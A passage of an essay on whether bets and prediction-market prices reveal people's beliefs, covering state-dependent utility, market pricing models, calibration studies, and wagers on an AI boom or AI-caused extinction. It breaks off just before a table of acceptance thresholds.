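One could ask her what she believes, or ask which she would prefer, "$50 and he has recovered" or "$50 and he is paralysed", and by how much. Edi Karni and David Schmeidler showed that answers to such questions, if they agree with her ordinary choices, determine how much money is worth to her in one state relative to the other, and therefore her credence (unless money is worth nothing in one of them). But nobody can offer her that choice, and in 2015 Baccelli concluded that any complete solution has to go beyond choices. Baccelli was more hopeful in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), arguing that the problem can be solved even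 if the person has no influence over the event. Tsakas proposes using bets on a related matter in which she has no stake once she knows how her husband is. This replaces a doubtful assumption with a more plausible one.

The theorem concerns only what an observer can learn from bets alone, so it does not support Nau and McCardle's view that there may be no separate belief to find. Hardly anyone infers beliefs from bets alone. For example, what we know about people and rain lets us dismiss the idea that the bettor with the 30-cent price is 90 percent sure of rain. But we know much less about what a pound would be worth to the surgeon after his wife's death, and he may not know himself.

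### Stephen Hawking's insurance policy

People sometimes bet on an event because they already stand to gain or lose from it. In December 1974, Stephen Hawking bet the physicist Kip Thorne that Cygnus X-1, a strong source of X-rays in our galaxy, was not a black hole. According to National Geographic (2018), both men were fairly certain that it was one. Hawking later explained that if black holes did not exist, much of his work would be wasted, but winning the bet would be some consolation. The handwritten terms, which Vice reproduced, also record that he has "a large investment in general relativity and black holes and desires an insurance ...".

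He staked a year of *Penthouse* against four years of *Private Eye*. If a year of either magazine was worth the same, he was paying 1/5 of the total stake, so a naive observer would infer that he gave Cygnus X-1 at least a 20 percent chance of not being a black hole. Let A be that proposition. At a price of 1/5 the betting odds are 1 to 4, and the payoff-weight formula gives the ratio of weights at which the bet was just worth taking:

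| Hawking's credence that it was not a black hole | How much more a magazine must be worth to him in that case |
|---|---|
| 20% | No more |
| 10% | 2.25 times |
| 5% | 4.75 times |
| 1% | 24.75 times |

So Hawking needed no insurance motive if he was 80 percent sure the object was a black hole, but if he was 99 percent sure, he would have needed an implausibly strong one, unless he was betting for fun. The bet was also rather imperfect insurance, since black holes could exist even if this object wasn't one.

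Being unhappy about an outcome does not by itself distort a price. Tsakas points out that adding a fixed amount of happiness or misery to a state leaves the inferred belief unchanged. The distortion depends on how much extra money would help in that state. The economist Noah Smith (2013), in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, says he might bet on Sarah Palin becoming president to offset some of his sadness if she did. He would then pay more than his credence. Baccelli describes an election expert who thinks a certain candidate will win but would pay nothing for a bet on him, because she considers him such a disaster that she would not care about any money she won under him. An observer who knows only that a bettor loathes a candidate therefore can't tell whether her price is too high or too low.

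Financial stakes are easier to interpret. Kadane and Robert Winkler analysed them in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999). If every dollar is worth the same to an expert, her stated probability will match her real one even if she has other stakes in the event. But suppose extra dollars matter less to her the richer she is. If the event would make her poor, she will overprice a ticket that pays when it happens, because she would have more use for the money then. If the event would make her rich, she will underprice the ticket.

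A commenter in a discussion of Noah Smith's post, *[LINK] Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, found himself in this position after landing an unusually good job. He was afraid that the company might go bankrupt and considered buying put options, which gain value when a share price falls. An observer might have taken the purchase for inside pessimism, when it would really have been a sign of how much he had to lose. (He decided against it, because he would have had to disclose the options to his employer.)

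### Bets or portfolios?

Noah Smith wrote his post as part of a dispute about whether commentators should bet on what they say. The dispute began the year before, when the statistician Nate Silver offered a bet on his presidential forecast and the public editor of the New York Times objected. The economist Alex Tabarrok defended Silver in *A bet is a tax on bullshit* (Tabarrok 2012). He wanted pundits to back their claims with money, so that loose talk would cost them money.

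Tabarrok knew that a bet might give Silver an interest in the result. Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market* quotes his proposal that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary at the odds implied by Silver's model, pick the side at random and tell him which side it was only after the election. This would keep Silver disinterested. Tabarrok says it would also make him care about accuracy, but that depends on his attitude to risk. Because the side is random, he breaks even on average at any odds. However, if his credence is c and his stated probability is q, the variance of his winnings is proportional to c(1−q)² + (1−c)q², which is smallest when q = c. Accuracy therefore reduces his risk, which gives him a reason to be accurate if he dislikes risk but not if he values every dollar equally.

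Noah Smith supports public betting but thinks that a single bet can be very misleading. He had bet Brad DeLong, another economist, that US inflation would exceed 5 percent by July 2015, at 50 to 1. Anyone who heard about this might infer that he gave high inflation a chance of at least 2 percent. But he had also bet *against* high inflation with Patrick Chovanec, giving him 25 to 1. In pizza dinners, the unit of both bets, he stood as follows:

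| | Bet with DeLong | Bet with Chovanec | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation exceeds 5% | +50 | −25 | +25 |
| It does not | −1 | +1 | 0 |

He would have made the pair of bets whatever he believed about inflation, so they reveal nothing about his belief. (He may have been less safe than he thought. The terms of the DeLong bet, in Bet On It's *Keynesian Bets*, also required unemployment not to average below 6 percent. Unless Chovanec's bet had the same clause, high inflation with low unemployment would have cost Noah Smith both bets.)

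He concluded that one has to look at the whole portfolio, as finance courses teach about all assets. Even without Chovanec, the bet with DeLong might have been insurance against inflation eroding his savings. The economist Tyler Cowen had already made the point in a tweet: "portfolios reveal beliefs, bets reveal personality traits and public posturing."

Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Cowen's and a keen bettor, replied in Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*. He argued that if portfolios revealed beliefs, Cowen should be able to look at a stranger's investments and say what the stranger thinks about economic policy or alien life, which nobody can do. People also leave their portfolios alone for years while changing their minds. Caplan had earlier argued in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that someone who holds an index fund is betting on economic policy, the resilience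 of the economy and several other things at once, whereas a bet can isolate one question. He thinks most people who are challenged to bet on inflation consider only inflation, not their investments, because they keep separate mental accounts.

Cowen answered on the blog Marginal Revolution that a person's real portfolio includes her career, her marriage and her use of time, which she does adjust. He also argued that Caplan should trust large investments over small bets, because Caplan's own theory of "rational irrationality" holds that people think more carefully as the personal stakes rise. If people hardly notice small changes in their portfolios, Cowen added, they can make a small bet out of pride, much as they support a basketball player.

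*Bets and Beliefs*, by Tabarrok, takes Caplan's side, though on more orthodox grounds. There are far more possible futures than assets, so investments can't express most beliefs, but a bet often creates a new asset. For example, Tabarrok once bet Caplan about how an expert would answer a question, and nobody could have hedged that on the stock market. Eli Dourado agrees in *Some points on betting*. He accepts that people are overexposed to their own success and can't easily bet against it, but thinks the prospect of winning should often outweigh such worries, so a refusal to bet is still informative.

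Caplan and Tabarrok have the stronger argument for most beliefs. But Tabarrok concedes too much when he says that portfolios would reveal beliefs if trading were free and every possible future had its own asset. The Smith who bets on exchange rates has a ticket for every possible outcome, in two currencies and at no cost, yet we still can't tell what his credences are. His complete portfolio reveals only the product of how likely he thinks each outcome is and how much money would be worth to him if it happened. The marriages and careers on Cowen's list have the same problem, since people choose them based on what they value as well as what they expect.

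Caplan's point about mental accounts is useful because someone who ignores her other affairs when she bets will price the ticket as if she had no prior stake. Experiments are needed to find out how often people do this. Noah Smith notes that researchers who ask for side bets on asset prices already worry that prior stakes will affect the bets, and that one precaution is to randomly assign some people to predict and others to invest.

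### How small is small enough?

It would be convenient if the whole problem disappeared for trivial sums. Kadane and Winkler found that shrinking the payments does bring the elicited probability to the true one, on condition that the expert has no other stake in the event. The condition is essential. Take two people who both have a credence of 1/2 in some event and both follow Bernoulli's logarithmic formula for the value of wealth. One has £100,000 whatever happens. The other has £100,000 if the event does not happen and £50,000 if it does. These are the most they would pay, in pence per pound of payout:

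| Payout of the ticket | Same wealth either way | Half as rich if the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| £50,000 | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| £10,000 | 48.8 | 65.2 |
| £100 | 50.0 | 66.7 |

As the bet shrinks, the first person's price approaches her credence, but the second person's moves away from hers. A large ticket would make up for much of the second person's loss, so the last pounds of the payout wouldn't be worth much more to her than usual. A tiny ticket still leaves her with only about half her wealth when it pays out, and on Bernoulli's formula each pound is then worth twice as much to her. The weights are therefore 2 to 1, and her price approaches 2/3.

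So the size of the *prior* stake needs checking. By the same formula, an event that would cost someone 1 percent of her wealth multiplies her betting odds by about 1.01, which raises the price by a quarter of a penny if her credence is 1/2. Noah Smith's worry about his savings involves a similarly small stake. If all his wealth were in cash, a year of 5 percent inflation instead of 2 percent would cost him about 3 percent of its buying power, and a credence of 2 percent would become a price of about 2.06 percent. He was right in theory, but such hedging is no reason to ignore a bet on moderate inflation.

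At those stakes, his other motives are a better reason for doubt. He says he made the bet with DeLong largely to publicise how low inflation was and to have an excuse for a good pizza, and the one with Chovanec so that he could write posts like the one in which he gives these reasons. A few dollars of expected loss will not deter someone who enjoys being seen to bet. Bets too small to be worth hedging with are also the most open to Cowen's complaint about posturing. Raising the stakes to discourage posturing makes them more attractive as hedges.

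Small stakes don't help either if the event changes what the money itself is worth. Suppose a woman with no savings to protect is 10 percent sure that prices will rise tenfold, and she can bet on it in dollars. If she wins, each dollar will buy a tenth of what it buys now. The formula gives odds of 1/9 × 1/10, or 1 to 90, so her fair price is about 1.1 cents per dollar of stake, roughly a ninth of her credence. That price is the same whether the stake is a dollar or a million dollars. Smith's price of 15/37 is likewise the same for one yen as for ¥1,500.

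Bettors can easily correct for inflation by tying the stakes to prices, as DeLong and Noah Smith did. If DeLong lost, he owed a dinner plus 49 times the price of the meal, whatever pizza cost by then. Changing the unit of payment would not help the surgeon, who would get less out of the pizza too.

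## What does a prediction market price measure?

Smith and the surgeon each set their prices alone. On a prediction market such as Polymarket or Kalshi, thousands of people trade the same one-dollar ticket on an event A, which produces a single price. If the ticket costs 30 cents, newspapers report a 30 percent chance. But the traders disagree about A (otherwise few of them would trade), so it is unclear whose belief the 30 percent is, if anyone's.

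### Whose belief is the price?

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, gave the first formal answer. In his model, traders value every dollar alike, are too small to move the price, and have fixed budgets. A trader whose credence in A is above the price expects a profit on every A ticket, so she spends her whole budget on A. A trader whose credence is below the price spends her whole budget on not-A, which costs 70 cents a ticket when A costs 30.

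Every ticket on A needs a matching ticket on not-A, because the exchange takes in a dollar for each pair and pays out a dollar at the end. Suppose the price of A is π and a fraction f of all the money is bet on A. Per dollar in the market, that money buys f/π tickets on A, and the rest buys (1−f)/(1−π) tickets on not-A. These numbers are equal only if f = π. So at a price of 30 cents, 30 percent of the money belongs to people with a credence above 0.3, and 70 percent belongs to people with a lower one. The price is a percentile of the traders' beliefs, weighted by money, and can be far from their average.

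How far the price is from the average credence depends on what the two groups believe. If rich and poor traders have the same spread of opinions, shares of money are also shares of people. The average credence is then lowest if the sceptical 70 percent are sure that A is false and everyone else is barely above 0.3, which gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. It is highest if the sceptics are barely below 0.3 and everyone else is certain of A, which gives 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.51. For any price π, the average lies between π² and 2π − π².

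| Price | Lowest possible average credence | Highest possible average credence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 30 cents | 9% | 51% |
| 50 cents | 25% | 75% |
| 95 cents | 90.25% | 99.75% |

Manski says that prices near zero or one are very informative about the average belief, because the range of possible averages is narrow there. That range is narrow in percentage points, but in proportion it is widest for unlikely events. At a price of 5 cents, the highest possible average is 39 times the lowest.

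Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that Manski had found the worst case. Hardly anybody bets everything she has on a small disagreement with the price. Their own traders follow Bernoulli's logarithmic formula. A trader with wealth y and credence c then buys

y(c − π) / [π(1 − π)]

tickets, where a negative number means that she sells. Her purchase is proportional to her wealth and to the distance between her credence and the price. Purchases and sales balance when the sum of y(c − π) over all traders is zero, so π must equal the average credence weighted by wealth. If wealth and opinion are unrelated, it is also the simple average. A price of 30 cents, which told Manski only that the average was somewhere between 9 and 51 percent, now means exactly 30 percent.

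Suppose a market consists of two camps with the same number of people. The doubters have $3 million and a credence of 0.2 in A, while the believers have $1 million and a credence of 0.6. If the traders have logarithmic utility, the price is (3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.6)/4, or 30 cents. If they bet everything, as in Manski's model, a quarter of the money goes on A and the price is 25 cents. The simple average of their credences is 0.4, and neither this average nor either price matches the credence of anyone in the market.

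Wolfers and Zitzewitz also modeled traders with other attitudes to risk. When beliefs were spread over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was usually within a point of the average credence. More disagreement widened the gap, especially at very high and very low prices. They also applied the models to the eve of the 2004 US election, when a ticket on George W. Bush cost 55 cents and 62 percent of people in polls thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. Every model they fitted to those two facts, including Manski's, put the average credence between 54 and 59 percent. The price was therefore within 4 points of the average credence in every model, though they expected the gap to be smallest at prices near 50 cents.

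Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) gave a quicker reply, questioning whether anyone had ever said that the price was the average belief. It argued that advocates of these markets claim the price is a good predictor, perhaps the best available, and that Manski had not offered a better one. This is a fair defence of the markets as forecasting tools, but it gives up the claim that the price measures what people believe.

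### When the event changes what everyone's money is worth

Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume that event A affects traders' wealth only through their tickets, so that there is "no hedging motive". This is nearly true for a football match, but it would not be true for an economic boom or slump. The standard theory of asset prices covers that case.

Consider a trader who can buy a tiny fraction of a ticket at a price of p dollars per ticket. Let u₀ be what one more dollar is worth to her today, and u_A what she now thinks one more dollar would be worth to her if A happened. Per ticket, she gives up p × u₀ and expects to gain P × u_A, where P is her credence in A. She keeps buying until the two are equal, which happens when

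p = P × (u_A/u₀).

The ratio u_A/u₀ is the stochastic discount factor, M, in outcome A. It is the value today of a dollar in that outcome, per unit of probability, and economists call it stochastic because it differs from one outcome to another. *Estimating the Stochastic Discount Factor from Option Prices* (2026) likewise builds M from the usefulness of extra consumption. Write 1_A for a quantity that is 1 if A happens and 0 if it doesn't. The price of the ticket is then

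p = E[M·1_A] = P × M_A,

where E is an average over all outcomes and M_A is the average of M over the ways in which A could happen. With M_N for the corresponding average if A does not happen, a safe dollar, which arrives in every outcome, costs b = P × M_A + (1−P) × M_N. Let q be the price of the ticket as a share of the price of a safe dollar, q = p/b. Then

q/(1−q) = [P/(1−P)] × [M_A/M_N].

This is the payoff-weight formula with M as the weight, and q is the risk-neutral probability of A. *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* (2026) describes such probabilities as rescaled prices that are "not necessarily empirical frequencies".

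The formula describes one trader, but all traders face the same price, so each adjusts her bets until her credence and weights fit it. The two camps have very different beliefs, but both can do this at 30 cents, with the believers buying about 1.43 million tickets from the doubters.

| | Doubters | Believers |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in A | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Wealth before betting | $3 million | $1 million |
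| Wealth afterwards if A happens | $2 million | $2 million |
| Wealth afterwards if it doesn't | $3.43 million | $0.57 million |
| Odds from credence | 1 to 4 | 3 to 2 |
| Ratio of weights, M_A/M_N | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| Product | 3 to 7 | 3 to 7 |

On Bernoulli's formula, the ratio of weights is the ratio of wealth if A does not happen to wealth if it does. Nobody had a stake in A before the betting. The bets gave both camps one, and they kept betting until nobody wanted to bet more at the going price. At that point they agreed only on the product of credence and weight.

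Now suppose that every trader is 30 percent sure of an AI-driven boom within three years, and that they would all be so much richer in a boom that a dollar would be worth half as much to them as without one. Then M_A/M_N is 1/2, the odds are 3/7 × 1/2 = 3/14, and q is 3/17, or about 0.18. Someone who read the price as a probability would think the traders were 18 percent sure. Even a trader who knew the true probability was 30 percent would sell at 25 cents, because she would pay out only in a boom, when a dollar would be worth half as much to her.

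Under Bernoulli's formula, her spending would have to double in the boom for an extra dollar to be worth half as much to her. Economists often assume that people are more cautious than this, so that the worth of an extra dollar falls with the second or fifth power of spending. With the fifth power, a 15 percent rise in spending is enough to halve it. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the fifth power best fitted prices and forecasts for American football games, although they warn against treating that as a robust measurement. People whose jobs would disappear in the boom would value an extra dollar more if it happened, so they would pay more than 30 cents.

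### Money locked up until settlement

A trader who buys a ticket that settles in three years pays now and has to wait until then to collect. For much of 2025, people on Polymarket could pay about 96 cents for a ticket that would pay $1 unless Jesus Christ returned by the end of the year. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, use this market to explain why a ticket can sell for less than a dollar even if traders don't doubt that it will pay. The buyer would earn about 4.2 percent, roughly what she might want for tying up her money for most of a year. They write the price as the expected payoff multiplied by a discount D, which is smaller the longer the wait.

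To estimate D, they looked for Polymarket contracts on which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week. The highest prices at each length of time before settlement implied that traders wanted a return of between 3.06 and 6.89 percent a year for waiting, depending on how strictly one defines "highest". In the unadjusted data, near-certain contracts were underpriced by about 1.7 cents more for every extra 100 days to settlement. Correcting for the discount removed between 48 and 88 percent of that pattern.

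Some of the discount they removed may have been real doubt. They left out contracts whose prices later reversed sharply, where doubt would have been justified, and they acknowledge that any remaining uncertainty makes their estimate of the discount too large. But a comparison with Kalshi, which pays interest on traders' balances, supports them, because near-certain contracts trade closer to a dollar there.

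If the same rates held for three years, someone who wanted a return of 4.36 percent a year (the middle estimate) would pay 15.5 cents (17.6/1.0436³) for the ticket on the boom, which is about half of her credence.

The trouble is that the discount can't apply to both sides. On Polymarket, anyone holding a Yes and a No ticket on the same question can exchange the pair for a dollar at once, so the two prices have to add up to about a dollar. If one side gets paid for waiting, the other side pays. In the market about Jesus, the sceptics were paid, and the ticket on his return cost about 4 cents as a result. The sceptics about a boom put up most of the money too, and might also insist on a return. These are the prices of the boom ticket in each case, in cents:

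| Return wanted per year | Buyers of Yes get it | Buyers of No get it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| 3.06% | 16.1 | 24.8 |
| 4.36% | 15.5 | 27.5 |
| 6.89% | 14.4 | 32.6 |

Every number in the table is based on a credence of 30 percent. In the right-hand column, the lock-up happens to offset much of the distortion from the boom, and at the highest rate it more than offsets it. Someone who saw only a price of 27.5 cents could not tell that two large errors had nearly cancelled.

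### How often do the tickets pay?

Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a probability of 70 percent happen 70 percent of the time. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, checked this for prices, using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. For each subject and each distance from the outcome, Le estimated the power b to which one must raise the betting odds to get the odds at which the events really happened. If b is 1, prices need no correction. If it is above 1, they are too close to 50 cents. Applying the Kalshi estimates to a 70-cent ticket gives these chances of a payout (leaving aside any general tilt towards Yes or No):

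| Subject | 12 to 24 hours before | 2 to 7 days before | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Finance | 70% | 71% | 73% |
| Weather | 68% | 73% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 68% | 71% | 69% |

Most of the entries are close to 70. Politics is the exception at all three distances, and its prices were too close to 50 cents on Polymarket as well. Political favourites are underpriced and long shots are overpriced, so a 10-cent political ticket a few days before the outcome would have only about a 2 percent chance of winning. Locked-up money might explain part of the right-hand column, but traders wouldn't need an 8-cent discount to wait a day for an election result. The estimates are also rougher than the number of trades suggests, since thousands of trades can depend on one election. Le attributes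 about half of the variation in b to noise.

Even in sports, calibration changes as a contract nears its end. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) examined 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey made between March and May 2026. Prices in the middle of a contract's life were close to the true frequencies. In the last ten minutes they were badly off, and hockey teams trading at 10 to 40 cents almost never won. Moshrefi suggests that people holding contracts on the losing team were insuring themselves by overpaying for the other team. But that would make favourites too expensive, and in these data they were too cheap. The data would better fit people selling winning contracts early to be safe, or prices lagging behind the game.

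Cheap contracts generally lose money for their buyers. *Makers and Takers*, by Whelan, Bürgi and Deng, finds that Kalshi contracts priced under 10 cents win far less often than buyers need to break even. *Are Prediction Market Prices Probabilities?* (Yang, 2026) estimates from 290,730 contracts that an event with a 10 percent chance trades at about 13.5 cents. Yang's model treats the excess as a charge for bearing risk, but the excess was larger on forecasting sites where people compete only for reputation, so the value people place on money cannot explain it there. The excess was close to zero in the markets with the most trading.

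### Do most traders have nothing else at stake?

*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), which compares Kalshi's prices with surveys and older financial markets, gives a reason to expect little distortion from hedging. It says that prices set by small investors capture beliefs "independent of the portfolio constraints and hedging motives" of large institutions. It also calls the same prices risk-neutral probabilities, which need not match beliefs. The two descriptions can both be right if an extra dollar is worth nearly the same to traders whether or not the event happens.

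Many contracts are on events that change the value of a dollar for hardly anyone, such as a hockey team winning, an actor getting an award or rain in Chicago. The same is true of small economic surprises. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) used Kalshi tickets on monthly US inflation. If a ticket on inflation above 0.3 percent costs 40 cents and one on inflation above 0.4 percent costs 15, the implied chance of a figure in between is 25 percent, and tickets at a series of thresholds give a whole distribution. The averages of these distributions missed the published figure by 0.17 percentage points (root mean square), against 0.33 for a forecast that repeated the previous month's figure.

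Angelini found that when inflation came in 0.1 points above economists' forecasts, the implied chance of inflation above 0.3 percent the next month rose by 4.7 percentage points, though the average forecast barely moved. Changed beliefs explain this rise better than the possibility that traders were buying insurance against inflation. A dollar buys almost the same after a month of 0.4 percent inflation as after a month of 0.3, so traders had little reason to insure, and higher contract prices did tend to precede high inflation.

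The reply is weaker for a recession, because a trader with a job and perhaps a house is exposed to one even without a portfolio. If a recession would cut her spending by 5 percent, Bernoulli's formula turns a credence of 30 percent into a price of 31 cents, a difference too small to notice. With the fifth power, the price is 36 cents. Diercks and colleagues found that Kalshi traders put "far more weight on extreme inflation and weak growth than surveys", as quoted in The Defiant's *Fed Research Finds Kalshi Markets Outperform Wall Street Surveys*. Hedging could explain the difference, since survey respondents hold no ticket that pays out in hard times, but it could also be that the economists surveyed were complacent.

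An AI boom would change how much money is worth to nearly everyone, including traders with no special exposure to it. Only traders who ignore the rest of their lives when they bet, as Caplan thinks people do, would price the ticket at 30 cents. There may be many of them now, but their influence should shrink as professional firms with large holdings elsewhere enter these markets. Susquehanna, a big trading firm, already makes markets on Kalshi.

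It is unclear how closely prediction markets and options markets are connected. Portnaya (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?*, compared a Polymarket contract that paid out if Bitcoin ended September 2023 above $27,000 with the price implied for the same payoff by options on the exchange Binance. The contract averaged 40.4 cents, and the options implied 34.8. A dollar in the same outcome should have the same value on both sites, so the 5.6-cent gap suggests that the two sites have separate groups of traders, with too little money moving between them. Her sample is only three Bitcoin contracts, and one of them was more often too cheap relative to the options than too expensive. Most event contracts can't be checked this way because, as Dalen (2025) points out in *Toward Black-Scholes for Prediction Markets*, no underlying asset lets a trader reproduce their payoff before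 the event is settled.

### Rare events that change the worth of money

The price of a ticket on an AI boom can differ from the probability of a boom, even though thousands of tickets on basketball games have been well calibrated. The games show that traders can judge probabilities and that money corrects their mistakes, but the traders in the boom example made no mistake. They were right that the probability was 30 percent, and they priced the ticket at 18 cents because they also knew what a dollar would be worth in a boom. Better-informed traders would not have moved the price any closer to 30 cents.

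Calibration studies can't easily detect this error. The ratio of weights is above 1 for a slump and below 1 for a boom, so the errors partly cancel when a study pools the two kinds of contract. A few contracts of either kind also barely affect the results of a study that includes a hundred thousand games. Studying a single boom doesn't solve the problem, because either outcome is weak evidence. A boom is 1.7 times as probable if its true chance is 30 percent as it is if its true chance is 18 percent, and the absence of a boom is 0.85 times as probable. A conventional statistical test would need contracts on about 80 separate booms to tell the two chances apart.

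The evidence is also thinnest at the prices where rare events trade. Le leaves out all trades below 5 cents and above 95, since a one-cent step means too much there. But a weight distorts the price of a rare event most in proportion to its probability. If a disaster has a 2 percent chance and would make a dollar worth three times as much to the survivors, its ticket should cost 5.8 cents, and a reader who took that price as the probability would overestimate the danger almost threefold. If the disaster would leave no survivors, the reader would underestimate the danger, because nobody would pay anything for the ticket.

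## Can people bet on an AI catastrophe?

A ticket that pays a dollar if humanity dies out is useless to its owner, because if it wins, nobody will be alive to pay or collect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) made this point in a footnote to *Existential Risks*, writing that "Only a fool would bet on human extinction". For this reason, he wrote, betting odds could illustrate what he meant by the probability of a disaster but could not define it.

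A dollar won after extinction has a payoff weight of zero, like the notes in Forgery, so the fair price of the ticket is zero whether the buyer's credence in extinction is 1 percent or 99 percent. (If she is completely certain, the formula gives no answer, because she will have no use for the money whichever side of the bet she takes.) A seller profits at any price above zero, since she will never have to pay out. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, a LessWrong post, suggests that this is largely why Polymarket and Kalshi have no such contracts.

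Manifold, a site where people trade with play money called mana, has markets on AI catastrophe. In mid-2026, James Dillard's market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 had 814 traders and a price of 14 percent. A trader who thinks the risk is much lower could buy No at 86, but would have to wait more than 73 years for a profit of 16 percent, or about 0.2 percent a year, so nobody has much reason to push the price down. The pseudonymous Scrooge McDuck, in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, thinks these markets "trade more like opinion polls", and a commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* calls them "mana-weighted polls". The 14 percent may well be what the traders sincerely think, but they would lose almost nothing by answering carelessly.

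A few loopholes would let people who bet on extinction collect. For example, the rules of Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030* count only biological humans, so if everyone had uploaded their minds to computers by then, Yes would win and they could collect. Such cases raise the fair price slightly above zero, but they have little to do with what most people fear.

### Prices for survivors

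Tickets on other events also become worthless if everyone dies before they settle. The LessWrong post illustrates this with a die. A ticket pays a dollar if the die shows 4, 5 or 6, but the bet is cancelled if it shows 1. The ticket wins in three of the five cases in which the bet is not cancelled, so its fair price is 60 cents instead of 50.

More generally, let X be extinction before the ticket settles. The fair price of a ticket on an event E is then

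P(E | not X) = P(E) × [1 − P(X | E)] / [1 − P(X)].

The payoff-weight formula gives the same price if each outcome's weight is the chance of surviving in it. The first and last rows of this table use the post's numbers, and the other two use invented numbers.

| Event | Credence | Chance the bet stands if it happens | Chance the bet stands if it doesn't | Fair price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die shows 4, 5 or 6 | 50% | 100% | 67% | 60 cents |
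| A treaty restricts AI | 30% | 95% | 70% | 37 cents |
| An AI disaster kills a million people | 10% | 50% | 100% | 5 cents |
| China invades Taiwan in 2025 | 9% | 99.8% | 96.7% | 9.3 cents |

Someone who read these prices as probabilities would overestimate the chance of the treaty and think the disaster about half as likely as the traders do. The effect barely changes the Taiwan price. An invasion would have disrupted the supply of advanced chips, delaying dangerous AI, but the post put the risk of extinction that year at only 3 percent to begin with. It concludes that the effect is too small to trade on until people expect a serious risk of extinction before their contracts settle.

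A market's price needs no correction if the market settles before any catastrophe can happen. The post imagines a president who may press a button that has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone three weeks later. If a market on whether he will press it settles before the three weeks are up, the winners get paid while they can still spend the money.

Nobody could discover this bias by checking old prices against results, because only survivors can check, and P(E | not X) is the correct frequency of E for them.

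Scrooge McDuck tries to get around this problem by using markets on smaller AI disasters, which would leave people alive to collect. He expects deaths from AI to follow a power law, as with plagues and wars, so that larger disasters are rarer by a predictable amount. If so, prices for small disasters would give some information about the chance of the largest one. But some people who expect AI to do little harm until it kills everyone at once could agree with him about the price of every smaller disaster and still disagree about extinction.

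Hanson proposed a stranger solution in *Refuge Markets*, on Overcoming Bias. People would trade something that stays valuable until just before the end, such as tickets to a place in a refuge, perhaps a mine with years of food. Each refuge would have a matching resort. Tickets to both could be valid only if, say, the United States and Russia had just broken off relations. The price of the resort ticket would rise with the chance of that event, and the refuge ticket would rise further if traders thought a disaster was likely to follow. This might work for a nuclear war. It would work less well for an AI that could hunt down survivors, because the refuge would then offer no protection and the danger would not raise the price of its tickets.

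### When money is only worth less

Abundance causes a milder version of the same problem. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but can't say whether for better or worse. He wins $5,000 if Caplan finds it plausible that at least one of several conditions held in some year up to the end of 2044. One condition is that world output, adjusted for inflation, was at least four times a stated benchmark. If Karnofsky's own spending had also quadrupled, each dollar of the prize would be worth a quarter as much to him on Bernoulli's formula. If he thought such a boom had a 1/2 chance, his fair price for a ticket paying $1 in that case would be 20 cents.

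A commenter on *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines* suggested staking shares of wealth, for example 1 percent of one bettor's net worth against 2 percent of the other's. On Bernoulli's formula, a 1 percent gain is worth the same however rich the bettor is, so a boom that enriched both bettors equally would no longer distort the price. The reply was that this didn't help, because the person looking for a bet wanted the arrival of advanced AI to go well and cared relatively little about his own influence afterwards. If so, changing the unit of payment can't fix the bet, and he has to receive his winnings in advance.

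### Paying the pessimist first

The economist Garett Jones described on Econlib in 2012 how someone who expects disaster can bet on it. She sells an "uninsurance policy", taking money now and paying out only if the disaster doesn't happen. Jones guessed that for each dollar she received, she would have to promise about $2 in twelve years if she could put up collateral, and maybe $4 if she couldn't. Those are returns of about 6 and 12 percent a year, so roughly half of the higher return would compensate the buyer for the risk that she wouldn't pay.

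Three wagers of this kind concern AI. In January 2017, Caplan announced one with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports a second with Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a much larger bet that Colbourn had already made with Vasco Grilo, a donor to animal charities.

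| | Optimist pays now | Pessimist repays later | Condition for repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky (2017) | $100 | $200 | AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030 |
| Caplan and Colbourn (2026) | $250 | $500 | The world has not ended by 1 January 2030 |
| Grilo and Colbourn (2024) | €10,000, sent to PauseAI | €20,000, in January 2028 | Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027 |

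All three repayments rise with US consumer prices. In the first bet, Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control. Caplan said he would have given the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect his winnings if it ended.

### What accepting the bet reveals

Suppose the pessimist receives one dollar now and owes R dollars, after inflation, in T years if the world survives. If she discounts future money at a real rate of r a year, a certain debt of R dollars would weigh on her like R/(1+r)^T dollars today. With a credence of P in doom, she gains from the bet when 1 is greater than (1−P) × R/(1+r)^T, which means that

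P > 1 − (1+r)^T / R.

R is 2 in all three wagers. These are the credences above which the pessimist should accept:
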